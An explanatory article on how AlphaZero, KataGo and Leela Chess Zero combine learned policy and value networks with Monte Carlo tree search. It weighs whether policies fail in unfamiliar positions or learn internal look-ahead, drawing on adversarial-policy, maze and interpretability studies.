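# Learned policies and decision-time search in superhuman game programs facing unfamiliar positions

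## How AlphaZero-style programs choose moves, with and without search

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and came to play all three better than any human. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it in 2017. Two open-source programs follow the same design: KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess. Each program combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win, all in a single pass. The search tries out continuations on an internal board before the program chooses a move.

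The idea of pairing search with evaluation is much older than AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces it to a paper that Alan Turing wrote in 1952, and Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked the same way. AlphaZero differs in that its evaluation comes entirely from self-play and its network plays respectable games even without search. Researchers can therefore study separately what the network and the search each do in positions unlike those in the training games.

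### The network's two outputs

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as a function, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers set by training. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and the part of the network that produces it is called the policy network, or policy. The program uses the rules of the game to set the probability of every illegal move to zero, then rescales the rest.

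The value network outputs a single number v between −1 and +1, the expected result for the player to move, with a loss counting as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. A value of 0 can mean either a near-certain draw or an unsettled position that either side may win. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), built on a single eight-GPU machine, therefore has a value network that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Its search uses the win probability minus the loss probability.

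The policy and value parts usually share most of their layers and split only near the end, so calling each one a "network" is slightly misleading. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that merging the two in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, made move prediction slightly less accurate but improved the value estimates and made the program much stronger overall. However, an error in how the shared layers represent the board could spoil both outputs.

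### One visit of the search

The search in these programs is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree whose root is the position on the board and whose branches are moves. The program grows the tree one position at a time, and each such step is a visit (many papers write "simulation" or "playout"). For every move a out of a position s in the tree, the program keeps three numbers:

- P(s,a), the probability that the policy gave the move, also known as its prior;
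- N(s,a), how many visits have gone through the move so far;
- Q(s,a), the average of the values that those visits brought back.

A visit begins with selection. From the root, the program takes the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves from s, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, sets c to 1.1; Braun uses 1.5. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. Having taken a move, the program applies the same rule in the position that follows, now from the opponent's side, and carries on down the tree until it steps outside it.

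Expansion adds the new position to the tree. Evaluation runs the network on it once, which supplies priors for its moves and a value for the position. If the game is over in that position, the program skips the network and uses the true result. Backup then carries the value up to the root, adding one to N and updating Q for each move along the way. The value's sign flips at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. When the program reaches its visit limit, it plays the root move with the most visits. It uses visits rather than Q because a move with a single, overly high evaluation can have a high average.

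Older Go programs judged a new position by playing random or semi-random moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero used the value network instead, so little about the search is still "Monte Carlo", although it is still called Monte Carlo tree search.

### How search can overturn the policy

In a typical case Braun describes, the network at first prefers a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and gradually shifts its visits to a safer move. As an invented example, suppose the player to move has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A wins the pawn. Let c be 1.5. An untried move starts with Q = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero (KataGo and Braun's program start it a little below the current estimate for the position). The total number of visits is treated as 1 on the first visit, because the bonus would otherwise be zero.

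The first visit to A stops just after the pawn is captured, and the value network returns +0.3. Every later visit to A goes at least one move deeper, into the dangerous reply, and the network returns −0.5. For B, it returns +0.1 on the first visit and +0.2 after that. For C, it returns −0.2.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | +0.3 |
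| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.26 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.34 | B | +0.2 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.37 | B | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 | B | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | C | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 | A | −0.5 |

In the third row, the search chooses a move other than the policy's favourite for the first time. By then A has two visits with an average evaluation of (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1, and its bonus is 1.5 × 0.6 × √2 / 3, or 0.42, for a total of 0.32. B has no visits, so its total is just its bonus, 1.5 × 0.3 × √2 = 0.64. After ten visits, A has four, B has five and C has one, so the program plays B. If the evaluations held steady up to 800 visits, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, B would end up with about 94 per cent of them.

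The later, peer-reviewed paper on AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, shows the program's search tree for one move of a game against the chess program Stockfish, at stages from a hundred visits to a million. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed one to d5.

In the worked example, the value network misjudged the position after A but judged the position one move later correctly, and the policy gave the dangerous reply a large enough prior for the search to try it at once. The example depends on both, and neither is guaranteed. Under the selection rule, the number of visits needed before the search tries a neglected move grows with the inverse square of the move's prior. If a move's starting value is 0.2 below the score of the leading move and c is 1.5, a move with a prior of 1 per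 cent is first picked after about 180 visits to the position it arises from. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 18,000 visits. Wu found a related problem while training KataGo, where a good move with a low prior might get one visit, receive a poor first evaluation, and then get no more visits. He addressed this by forcing a minimum number of visits to moves at the root during training.

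Wu also notes that when all the moves have the same value, the rule spreads visits roughly in proportion to the priors. So the search keeps the policy's ranking of moves unless their evaluations differ enough to change it. Those evaluations come from the same network as the policy, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game.

### Training by self-play

Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before each move. For every position it stores the share of root visits that each move received, π, and once the game is over it adds the result, z. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to reduce

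(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + a small penalty on large weights.

The first term trains the value network to predict the actual results of games. The second is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the search's visit shares, so training moves the policy towards those shares. In the three-move example, the policy started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search produced new targets of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The updated network then guides the searches in the next round of games, and those searches produce the next targets. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games in this way.

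In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe rounds of training in which a search improves on the network's policy and the network then learns to imitate the search. Because these rounds repeat, a network late in training imitates searches guided by an earlier network, which had itself learned from previous searches. One pass of the final network can therefore condense far more lookahead than any single 800-visit search contains. However, some information is lost in the process, and the network learns only from positions in the self-play games used in training.

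Programs vary the positions they train on. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, and AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each training game at random in proportion to their visits. Braun started roughly half of his training games after a few random legal moves and the other half from stored positions with promising branches still to explore. The amount of search also matters. Wu found that the results of short searches seldom differ much from the policy, so the policy learns little from them. KataGo therefore ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns, used shorter searches on the rest to finish more games, and trained only on the fully searched turns.

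Amortized optimization means computing answers during training and storing them in a function that the program uses later. Explicit optimization, or direct optimization, means comparing options against an objective when making a decision. Policy-only play is a clear example of amortized optimization. MCTS combines the two, because it compares options during play but relies mostly on stored estimates to do so. An influential argument about where learned policies fail depends on this distinction.

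### KataGo, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

KataGo differs from AlphaZero mainly in its training. Its network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, and its self-play games vary in rules and board size. Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess, and its more recent networks use the transformer design used in language models. Unlike these three programs, Stockfish has no policy network. It runs an alpha-beta search, which follows each side's best replies through an enormous number of positions and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Stockfish scored positions with a handcrafted formula when it played AlphaZero, and has used a small, fast neural network since 2020.

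In the match that Silver and colleagues reported in the peer-reviewed paper, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. The programs also combine evaluations differently. Stockfish's alpha-beta search assumes best play by both sides and passes up a single value, so one badly overrated position can decide the move, whereas AlphaZero's MCTS averages the evaluations. In the 2017 AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel across a large part of the tree. That seems right for errors in different directions, but averaging would not remove an error that the network repeats in every position down a branch.

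### Measuring play with and without search

In policy-only play, the program chooses the move to which its policy gives the highest probability, without any search. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament this way. A budget of one visit usually produces the same move, because the first visit only evaluates the root.

In one-move lookahead with the value network, the program makes each legal move in turn on its internal board, runs the value network on each resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. In a chess middlegame, this takes thirty or forty passes of the network, compared with one for policy-only play. Whether it counts as search depends on the definition, because it uses the rules to generate the next positions but never examines a reply. In the three-move example, it would have chosen A and fallen into the trap,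 because the value just after A was +0.3, the best of the three.

Search effort is usually measured in visits per move. Braun prefers visits to seconds because, with a fixed number of visits, faster hardware finishes sooner instead of searching more. Visits are a less fair way to compare programs, since a visit takes more computation with a larger network. Programs also often keep the relevant part of the tree from one move to the next, so a nominal 800-visit search may use results from more than 800 visits.

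Playing strength comes in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences have meaning. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or 10 to 1. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the natural exponential instead of a power of ten, which would give 0.62 for a 200-point lead. The paper itself gives 0.75 for that lead, so base ten is evidently intended.) Braun's program rated 1,658 with the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 visits per move. By this formula, the policy alone would score about one point in ten thousand games against the full program. That score was not measured directly, because Braun played each version against Stockfish at fixed settings near that version's strength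 and placed the results on a common scale.

Elo ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. Silver and colleagues tied AlphaGo Zero's rating scale to matches against human professionals, because ratings from games among versions of one program come out unrealistically high. In chess, strong players also draw so often that differences in skill produce smaller differences in Elo.

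### Three kinds of unfamiliar position

A position is off-distribution for a network if positions like it were rare or absent in its training data. The program trains on games it plays against itself, so whether a position is off-distribution has little to do with whether a human player would find it strange. The term also covers cases that differ considerably from one another.

Some positions are rare but natural, meaning that they can arise under the ordinary rules from the ordinary starting position but seldom do when a strong program plays itself. Examples include an ending in which one side has five knights and a completely locked board that both players could have avoided. The network has probably trained on positions that loosely resemble these, and how much it has learned about them depends on how often self-play produced similar positions.

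Other positions come from changed rules or set-ups, such as shuffling the pieces on the back rank, removing a queen before the first move, or playing Go on a smaller board. If the programmers update the rules inside the search, it generates legal moves and scores finished games correctly, but the network's estimates still come from training on the original game. What counts as a change depends on the program. A 13×13 board was outside the training of AlphaGo Zero, which used only 19×19 boards, but is routine for KataGo.

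The remaining kind consists of positions found by an opponent built to exploit the program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained one program, the adversary, solely to beat another, the victim, whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary learned from its own turns in games against the victim, and its search took the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network, which it could query freely. On the board, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The resulting positions are legal but far from a random sample, because the training selected positions where the victim makes mistakes. As Wang and colleagues note, self-play tends to find and remove the easy exploits, so a dedicated adversary finds the ones that self-play missed.

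If a program plays badly in a random sample of rare positions, or after a change of rules, we learn something about how well its knowledge carries over on average. A loss to an adversary shows that the program has at least one weakness and that someone with enough access and computing power can find it. The loss alone doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, or whether an opponent simply trying to play well would ever have exposed this one.

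## The view that a policy stores past search and fails outside its training

On this view, a policy network stores condensed results from searches the program ran during training, and it returns a move in one pass. It plays well in positions where those results apply, but it cannot work out a new answer in other positions. Decision-time search can, because it starts from the rules and the current position, even if nothing similar came up in training.

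There is good evidence that a policy stores past search, though not literally. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network learned by imitating an MCTS program that had no network of its own and ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on about 400,000 of the program's moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. It had not stored the moves literally, since a version trained on the first 100,000 disagreed with the search's choice almost half the time. Anthony and colleagues took the later batches of training positions from the network's own games, so that it would train on the kind of position it was going to meet. The result is therefore little evidence of how the network would play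 in other kinds of position.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher then working with the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that direct and amortized optimizers differ in how they handle unfamiliar situations. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized optimizer is limited by how well its learned function generalizes. In chess, his example, a pure search program needs only the rules and a vast amount of computation, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

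*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives a formal version of this idea. Let x be a situation, y a possible answer and f(y; x) a score for that answer, with lower scores better. Direct optimization finds the y that minimizes f for a given x. Amortized optimization trains a model ŷ_θ(x) to predict that y, by minimizing a loss averaged over a probability distribution p(x) of situations. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never evaluates f after training, and "semi-amortized" if it does. The tutorial deals with continuous answers rather than a list of legal moves, but the same distinction applies to game programs. A program that plays from its policy alone is fully amortized, because no step checks whether the chosen move wins. Amortization is useful because it is fast. In one of Amos's examples, a trained model takes 0.4 milliseconds to do what takes a conventional solver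 8 seconds.

Millidge describes AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a hybrid. Its central tree search is a direct optimizer, and its learned policy and value estimates make that search computationally feasible. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, gives a reason for combining search with learning. A search tree keeps separate statistics for each move in each position, so it can distinguish two moves that a network would lump together. But the tree carries nothing over to the next game, while a network retains what it has learned.

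Readers raised several objections to Millidge's post, including that it divides the two categories too sharply. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats them as the ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero is amortized at one visit per move and mostly direct at a million, and no specific number of visits marks the change. Another reader, commenting on the same summary, asked whether "direct optimizer" was just a new name for a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. The terms overlap, but AlphaZero is a direct optimizer without being a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote its search by hand instead of training the model to search.

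A more damaging objection concerns what a network can do in one pass. Millidge argued that direct optimization takes a lot of iteration, which a network with a fixed number of layers and no loops can hardly carry out. Critics answered that nobody knows what direct optimization requires, and that the space of such networks is large enough to contain some that search internally. One of them pointed to language models' success at imitating people who plan. Another reader replied that this is weaker evidence than it seems, since a network could learn many habits that add up to goal-directed behaviour without searching. Behaviour alone can't show whether a network searches, but researchers have since found some signs of look-ahead inside game networks, which is the basis of a rival view.

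Millidge held that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one finds only the best fit to its data. One reader pointed out that unlimited computation could also produce an unlimited data set, which would include unusual situations. This is a fair point in principle for AlphaZero, which generates its own data through self-play. In practice, a self-play program spends most of its additional games on the kinds of position it already steers towards, so ten times as many games won't necessarily cover close to ten times the variety.

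### The argument from training

The case for expecting failure outside the training games rests on the way training adds up errors. Let d(s) be the share of training positions that are position s, and ℓ_θ(s) the loss there for a network with weights θ. Training reduces

L(θ) = Σ_s d(s) · ℓ_θ(s).

If some rare class of positions makes up a share ε of the training data, this splits into

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_common + ε · L_rare.

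Suppose, for example, that ε is one in 100,000, and that the policy prefers the right move in every common position and a wrong move in every rare one. Its error rate is then 0.001 per cent in training but 100 per cent in the rare class. The second rate is the one that matters if an opponent can steer the game into rare positions.

AlphaZero's policy loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than an error rate does, but the class of rare positions still contributes very little to it. If the search always settles on the right move and the policy gives that move a probability of one in a million, each rare position has a loss of ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. The whole class then adds about 0.00014 to the average loss, and a minute improvement in ordinary positions would lower that average as much as fixing every rare one. When ε is zero, the second term disappears and training puts no direct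 pressure on what the policy does in the rare positions.

In positions unlike those in its training, the policy's behavior depends on which of many possible functions training happened to find. If recapturing is the best move in every training position where a player has just lost a piece, the rules "always recapture" and "recapture unless it allows checkmate" fit the data equally well. Self-play can make such gaps worse, because a program that has learned to avoid a type of position stops producing examples of it. Its search may still have to evaluate such positions when an opponent heads for them.

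However, a policy can still give the right answer where training put no pressure on it to do so. Within a few dozen moves, most chess games reach a position that no one has played before, so even in an ordinary game a policy spends much of its time on positions that were not in its training data, and it plays them well. Millidge accepts that deep learning generalizes well from large amounts of reasonably representative data. Whether a policy fails therefore depends on how different a position has to be before the learned function stops working, which the formula doesn't specify.

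In very small games, researchers can check a value network against the true result in every legal position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, after training AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe. With search, the program played perfectly, but its value network was confidently wrong in about 4 per cent of positions, typically scoring a won position as lost or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. These large errors disappeared when Grupen and colleagues started the training games from random legal positions, so that the program visited every position many times. This suggests that the errors came from gaps in training coverage rather than from an inability of the network to represent the right values.

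Still, the finding fits the view slightly awkwardly, because it concerns the value network, and the policy still picked the winning move in many of the positions where the value was badly wrong. If the value network is weaker than the policy in rare positions, search is a less obvious remedy, because it relies on the value network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) comes closer to testing the policy itself. It reports that AlphaZero's results fell considerably when it had to play without search, and concludes that the policy is only good enough to guide a search and may not generalize to lesser-known positions. In that test, AlphaZero sampled its moves from the policy's probabilities, which allows an occasional bad move and makes the policy look weaker than if it always played the most probable move.

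*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Min and Motani, 2022) changes the board by adding a brick that blocks one square. AlphaZero trained with the brick always on the same square. With that layout, it won all 100 games against a minimax player, a program that searches every line to the end. With a second layout, it lost all 100. Placing the brick at random on one of two squares during training was enough for another version to win every game in both layouts. Min and Motani suggest that this variety taught the network what a brick does, whereas the first version had only memorized the brick's position. Such lopsided scores probably mean that the programs repeated much the same game, so the 100 games are weaker evidence than 100 varied games would be. But the results fit the view that a policy fails outside its training.

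### Is AlphaGo a consequentialist?

*Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, posted on the forum LessWrong by faul sname in December 2023, questions the view that AlphaGo uses search to choose moves for their consequences and that its policy only saves time. The value network and the simulated games resemble parts of a consequentialist, which predicts what each move will lead to and picks the best, while the policy network seems to work more by habit. DeepMind's tests showed that AlphaGo played much better with the policy network than without it, and faul sname wondered why adding habit to calculation would help.

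Most replies favoured the explanation that the policy narrows the search. A Go board has 361 points, so a uniform guess would give each opening move a probability of about 0.3 per cent. In one position shown in the AlphaGo paper, the policy gave the move eventually chosen 35 per cent. One reader noticed that the version without the network fell back on a simpler move predictor, not a uniform guess, so the policy narrows the search less than these figures suggest. Another reply pointed out that the moves most worth searching are not always the ones most likely to win. A type of sacrifice that usually fails but is occasionally brilliant is worth checking every time. The policies of AlphaZero and KataGo learn directly which moves are worth searching, because they are trained to predict each move's share of search visits, although the original AlphaGo's policy learned from the moves of human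 experts.

faul sname's own favourite explanation was different: the value network makes small errors, and a program that simply takes the highest estimate will tend to pick moves that exploit them, such as moves that hide a loss without averting it. A policy trained separately would hold it back. One reader guessed that AlphaGo without its policy network, but with forty times the computation, would be stronger still. faul sname doubted it, on the grounds that DeepMind would probably have tried it and reported the result. Neither of them had run the experiment.

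In a similar forum dispute over AlphaZero, one side claimed that the program pursues victory in the full sense, because a long enough search reaches the end of every line, where true results replace the network's estimates. The network is then only a cache of earlier results that speeds up the calculation without changing what it calculates. The other side objected that AlphaZero never searches for nearly that long. With realistic amounts of search, most of its strength comes from the network's evaluations, which may track things that correlated with winning in training rather than winning itself. Both descriptions are accurate, but for different amounts of search. The cache argument holds in the limit, which chess and Go programs approach only close to the end of a game.

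A program can also be called a consequentialist purely on the basis of what best predicts its behavior. According to a passage published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, the best prediction of AlphaGo's next move is whatever leads to a winning board, regardless of how the program chose it. Anyone who could predict a systematic departure from that rule would have found an inefficiency in the program. By that standard, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained found one, because it could exploit predictable mistakes by a superhuman Go program.

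Some of the disagreement is about what "policy" means. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, recommends the neutral term "policy" for what reinforcement learning produces, meaning the trained network together with the rule for drawing outputs from it. He argues that calling the system an "agent" assumes without evidence that it plans. In the comments, readers disagreed over whether AlphaZero's policy includes its search. One found it confusing to include the search, since the policy network is only one ingredient of the search. Another cited the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which defines a policy as any mapping from situations to actions and allows it to involve a search. The claim that policies fail outside their training is about one pass of the network if "policy" excludes search, but about the entire program if it includes search, and the view's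 own supporters would reject that broader claim.

A review of Turner's post defines an agent by its performance, as a system that achieves its goal across a wide variety of unfamiliar environments. The reviewer doubts that a trained policy would qualify, because it may become useless outside its training environment.

### What the view predicts

One way to test this view is to measure how many Elo points a program gains over policy-only play when it searches with n visits per move, separately for familiar and unfamiliar positions. If the view is right, the gain should be larger in unfamiliar positions, and the program's mistakes there should disappear as n grows, until it plays them about as well as familiar ones.

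Testing the first prediction requires comparing familiar and unfamiliar positions that have similar numbers of captures and threats. Search helps more in positions full of these than in quiet ones, so if the unfamiliar positions have more of them, the gain from search could grow even if the policy generalizes well. The view would be weakened if policies kept most of their strength on altered boards, which experiments with shuffled starting positions in chess can test.

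The second prediction is reliable with unlimited visits but much less reliable with the number a program can run in practice. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. A practical search can correct the network's initial misjudgment of a position only if the network evaluates the positions a few moves later more accurately, or if the search reaches the end of the game.

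In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) accept that a large enough search would make up for a wrong network, but in their experiment even fairly large searches hardly improved standard AlphaZero. They trained it to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a gap at one end, and then moved both gaps to the opposite ends. The search used the new maze, but the network still rated the squares in front of the closed gap highly. Walking into the wall carried no penalty except a 5 per cent discount per step for delay, so a search could use up its visits there.

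Tamassia and Böhmer then kept the same network but changed the search. The new version followed the most promising line more deeply, kept its tree from one step to the next, and never returned to a square it had already visited on the same path. It solved both reversed mazes with few visits. Without the rule against returning, it almost always failed, and even a tree of 512 positions didn't reach past the wall. Chess and Go have their own rules against endless repetition, so this problem doesn't carry over to them. But the same inaccurate network failed with one search and succeeded with another, which suggests that the prediction should account for where the added visits go as well as how many there are.

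## The view that strong policies learn to look ahead

On this view, training gives a strong policy network both the stored results of past search and a procedure for working out what will happen a few moves later, which runs within a single forward pass. Such a policy could find the right move in a position unlike any in its training games, because it would compute the move instead of relying on stored results.

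Millidge doubted that a network without loops could look ahead. In principle, though, training could unroll a loop of fifteen iterations into fifteen layers, each doing the work of one iteration. Each layer processes the whole board at once, so it could extend several lines of play in parallel. But the number of layers limits how far ahead the network can look, and the network has to learn the same step separately in each layer because the layers don't share weights.

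Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. They say a network looks ahead if it represents particular moves it is likely to make later and these representations affect the move it chooses now. They reserve "search" for a network that also compares several lines of play.

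### Evidence from inside Leela

The version of Leela they studied is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Without search, it is rated roughly 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line. They kept only puzzles where the large network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and a much smaller Leela network gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one definite future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White gives check with a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's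 turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

Their main method, activation patching, measures how much the network's output depends on one small part of its activations. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn. The change spoiled the winning move in the large network's estimate but hardly affected the small network's output. They ran the large network on both boards, then reran it on the original board with one square's activations in one layer replaced by those from the corrupted run. They measured the effect as the fall in the winning move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

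In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the corrupted square and the one where the first move lands, which are also expected to matter. Patching the most damaging of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent down to about 37.

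The next experiments traced where this information goes. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much to copy. One of Leela's 360 heads, in layer 12, stood out. In 30 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting only that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

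Another 78 heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues tested these heads on puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked information from leaving its landing square in the rook heads alone, which should hide what the rook would do from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

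Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of another network's activations. For each square y it computes a score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_1 + c,

where h_y and h_1 are the activations on square y and on the landing square of the first move, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe then converts the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 it identified the landing square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

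A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might never use it. Patching shows that a square matters, but not that it matters because of a future move. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on both methods identifying the same squares. In an interview with Filan (2024), *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said he would be wary of any claim about the mechanism based on the probe alone. He also said that he and his colleagues had not managed to make Leela choose a different move, one picked by the experimenter, by adding something to its activations.

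The paper's stated limits are that it doesn't describe the algorithm, follows only one line of play in each puzzle, and covers only unusually complex positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects are weaker in the rest of the chosen puzzles, and some puzzles showed no effect. Jenner told Filan that some look-ahead is probably always running, but that simpler rules of thumb often settle the move without it. In a 2024 forum post, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, he adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

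### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had some effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The count starts with the move about to be played and includes both sides' turns, so seven moves are four by the player and three by the opponent.

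The results depended heavily on the pattern of squares. The player's later moves mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, and least when they landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The head in layer 12 responded to these patterns in much the same way whether they came early or late in the line. Cruz concludes that Leela has learned mechanisms it reuses at different depths, rather than a separate rule for each depth. But a mechanism that works well after a sacrifice and poorly after other exchanges falls short of a general ability to calculate.

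To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz looked for puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Only about 600 out of 4 million met this and the other conditions. Damaging the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as one would expect if Leela were comparing the two lines. The effects were smaller than in the single-line tests, and the four groups of puzzles that Cruz reports are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. Jenner told Filan about a similar test on a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack. Interfering with either one alone left Leela's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it. Jenner and his co-authors never turned this into a systematic experiment.

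A commenter on Jenner's post connected the short range of the look-ahead to another chess network, built to play without search, that gained little from having more than about eight layers. The commenter suspected that a deeper look-ahead is hard to learn across layers that each have their own weights, and suggested trying a network whose layers share them.

### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

The LessWrong user p.b. accepted the measurements but thought Leela might simply have learned patterns several moves long. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, it could have learned that the knight move tends to win when the king is on h8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a network's answer would still depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would spoil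 it in the same way.

p.b. argued that the difference between looking ahead and relying on patterns appears only in new cases. If no training game had contained a bishop blocking this kind of mate, only a network that looks ahead would detect the block. Jenner replied that the two lie on a continuous range. A network might learn the bishop's defence for these exact squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for any rook mate, or for mates by other pieces too, and he saw no point at which pattern recognition becomes look-ahead. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. p.b. considered the breadth of the pattern irrelevant, because someone who calculates can be nearly certain of a mate unlike any they have seen before.

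Jenner treats internal search as a matter of degree, which leaves open how much of it Leela does. But he doubts that Leela meets the stricter definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019, which requires an explicit representation of the objective.

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. also tested Leela on problems by chess composers, which are designed to be hard to guess and differ somewhat from the positions the network was trained on. Filtering left 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's policy chose the correct first move in slightly more than half. If it did so by looking ahead to the mate, its value output should have shown a nearly certain win. Instead, the average win probability was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved, regardless of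 their length, and about 30 per cent for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to around zero even in the solved problems.

Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a player who calculates finds longer ones harder. This is weak evidence against look-ahead because, as p.b. points out, composers probably make the first move more surprising in short problems. The low win probabilities are harder to explain if Leela looks ahead. In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues attribute the look-ahead to "the policy and value network", and a mate found in the layers shared by the policy and value outputs should normally affect both.

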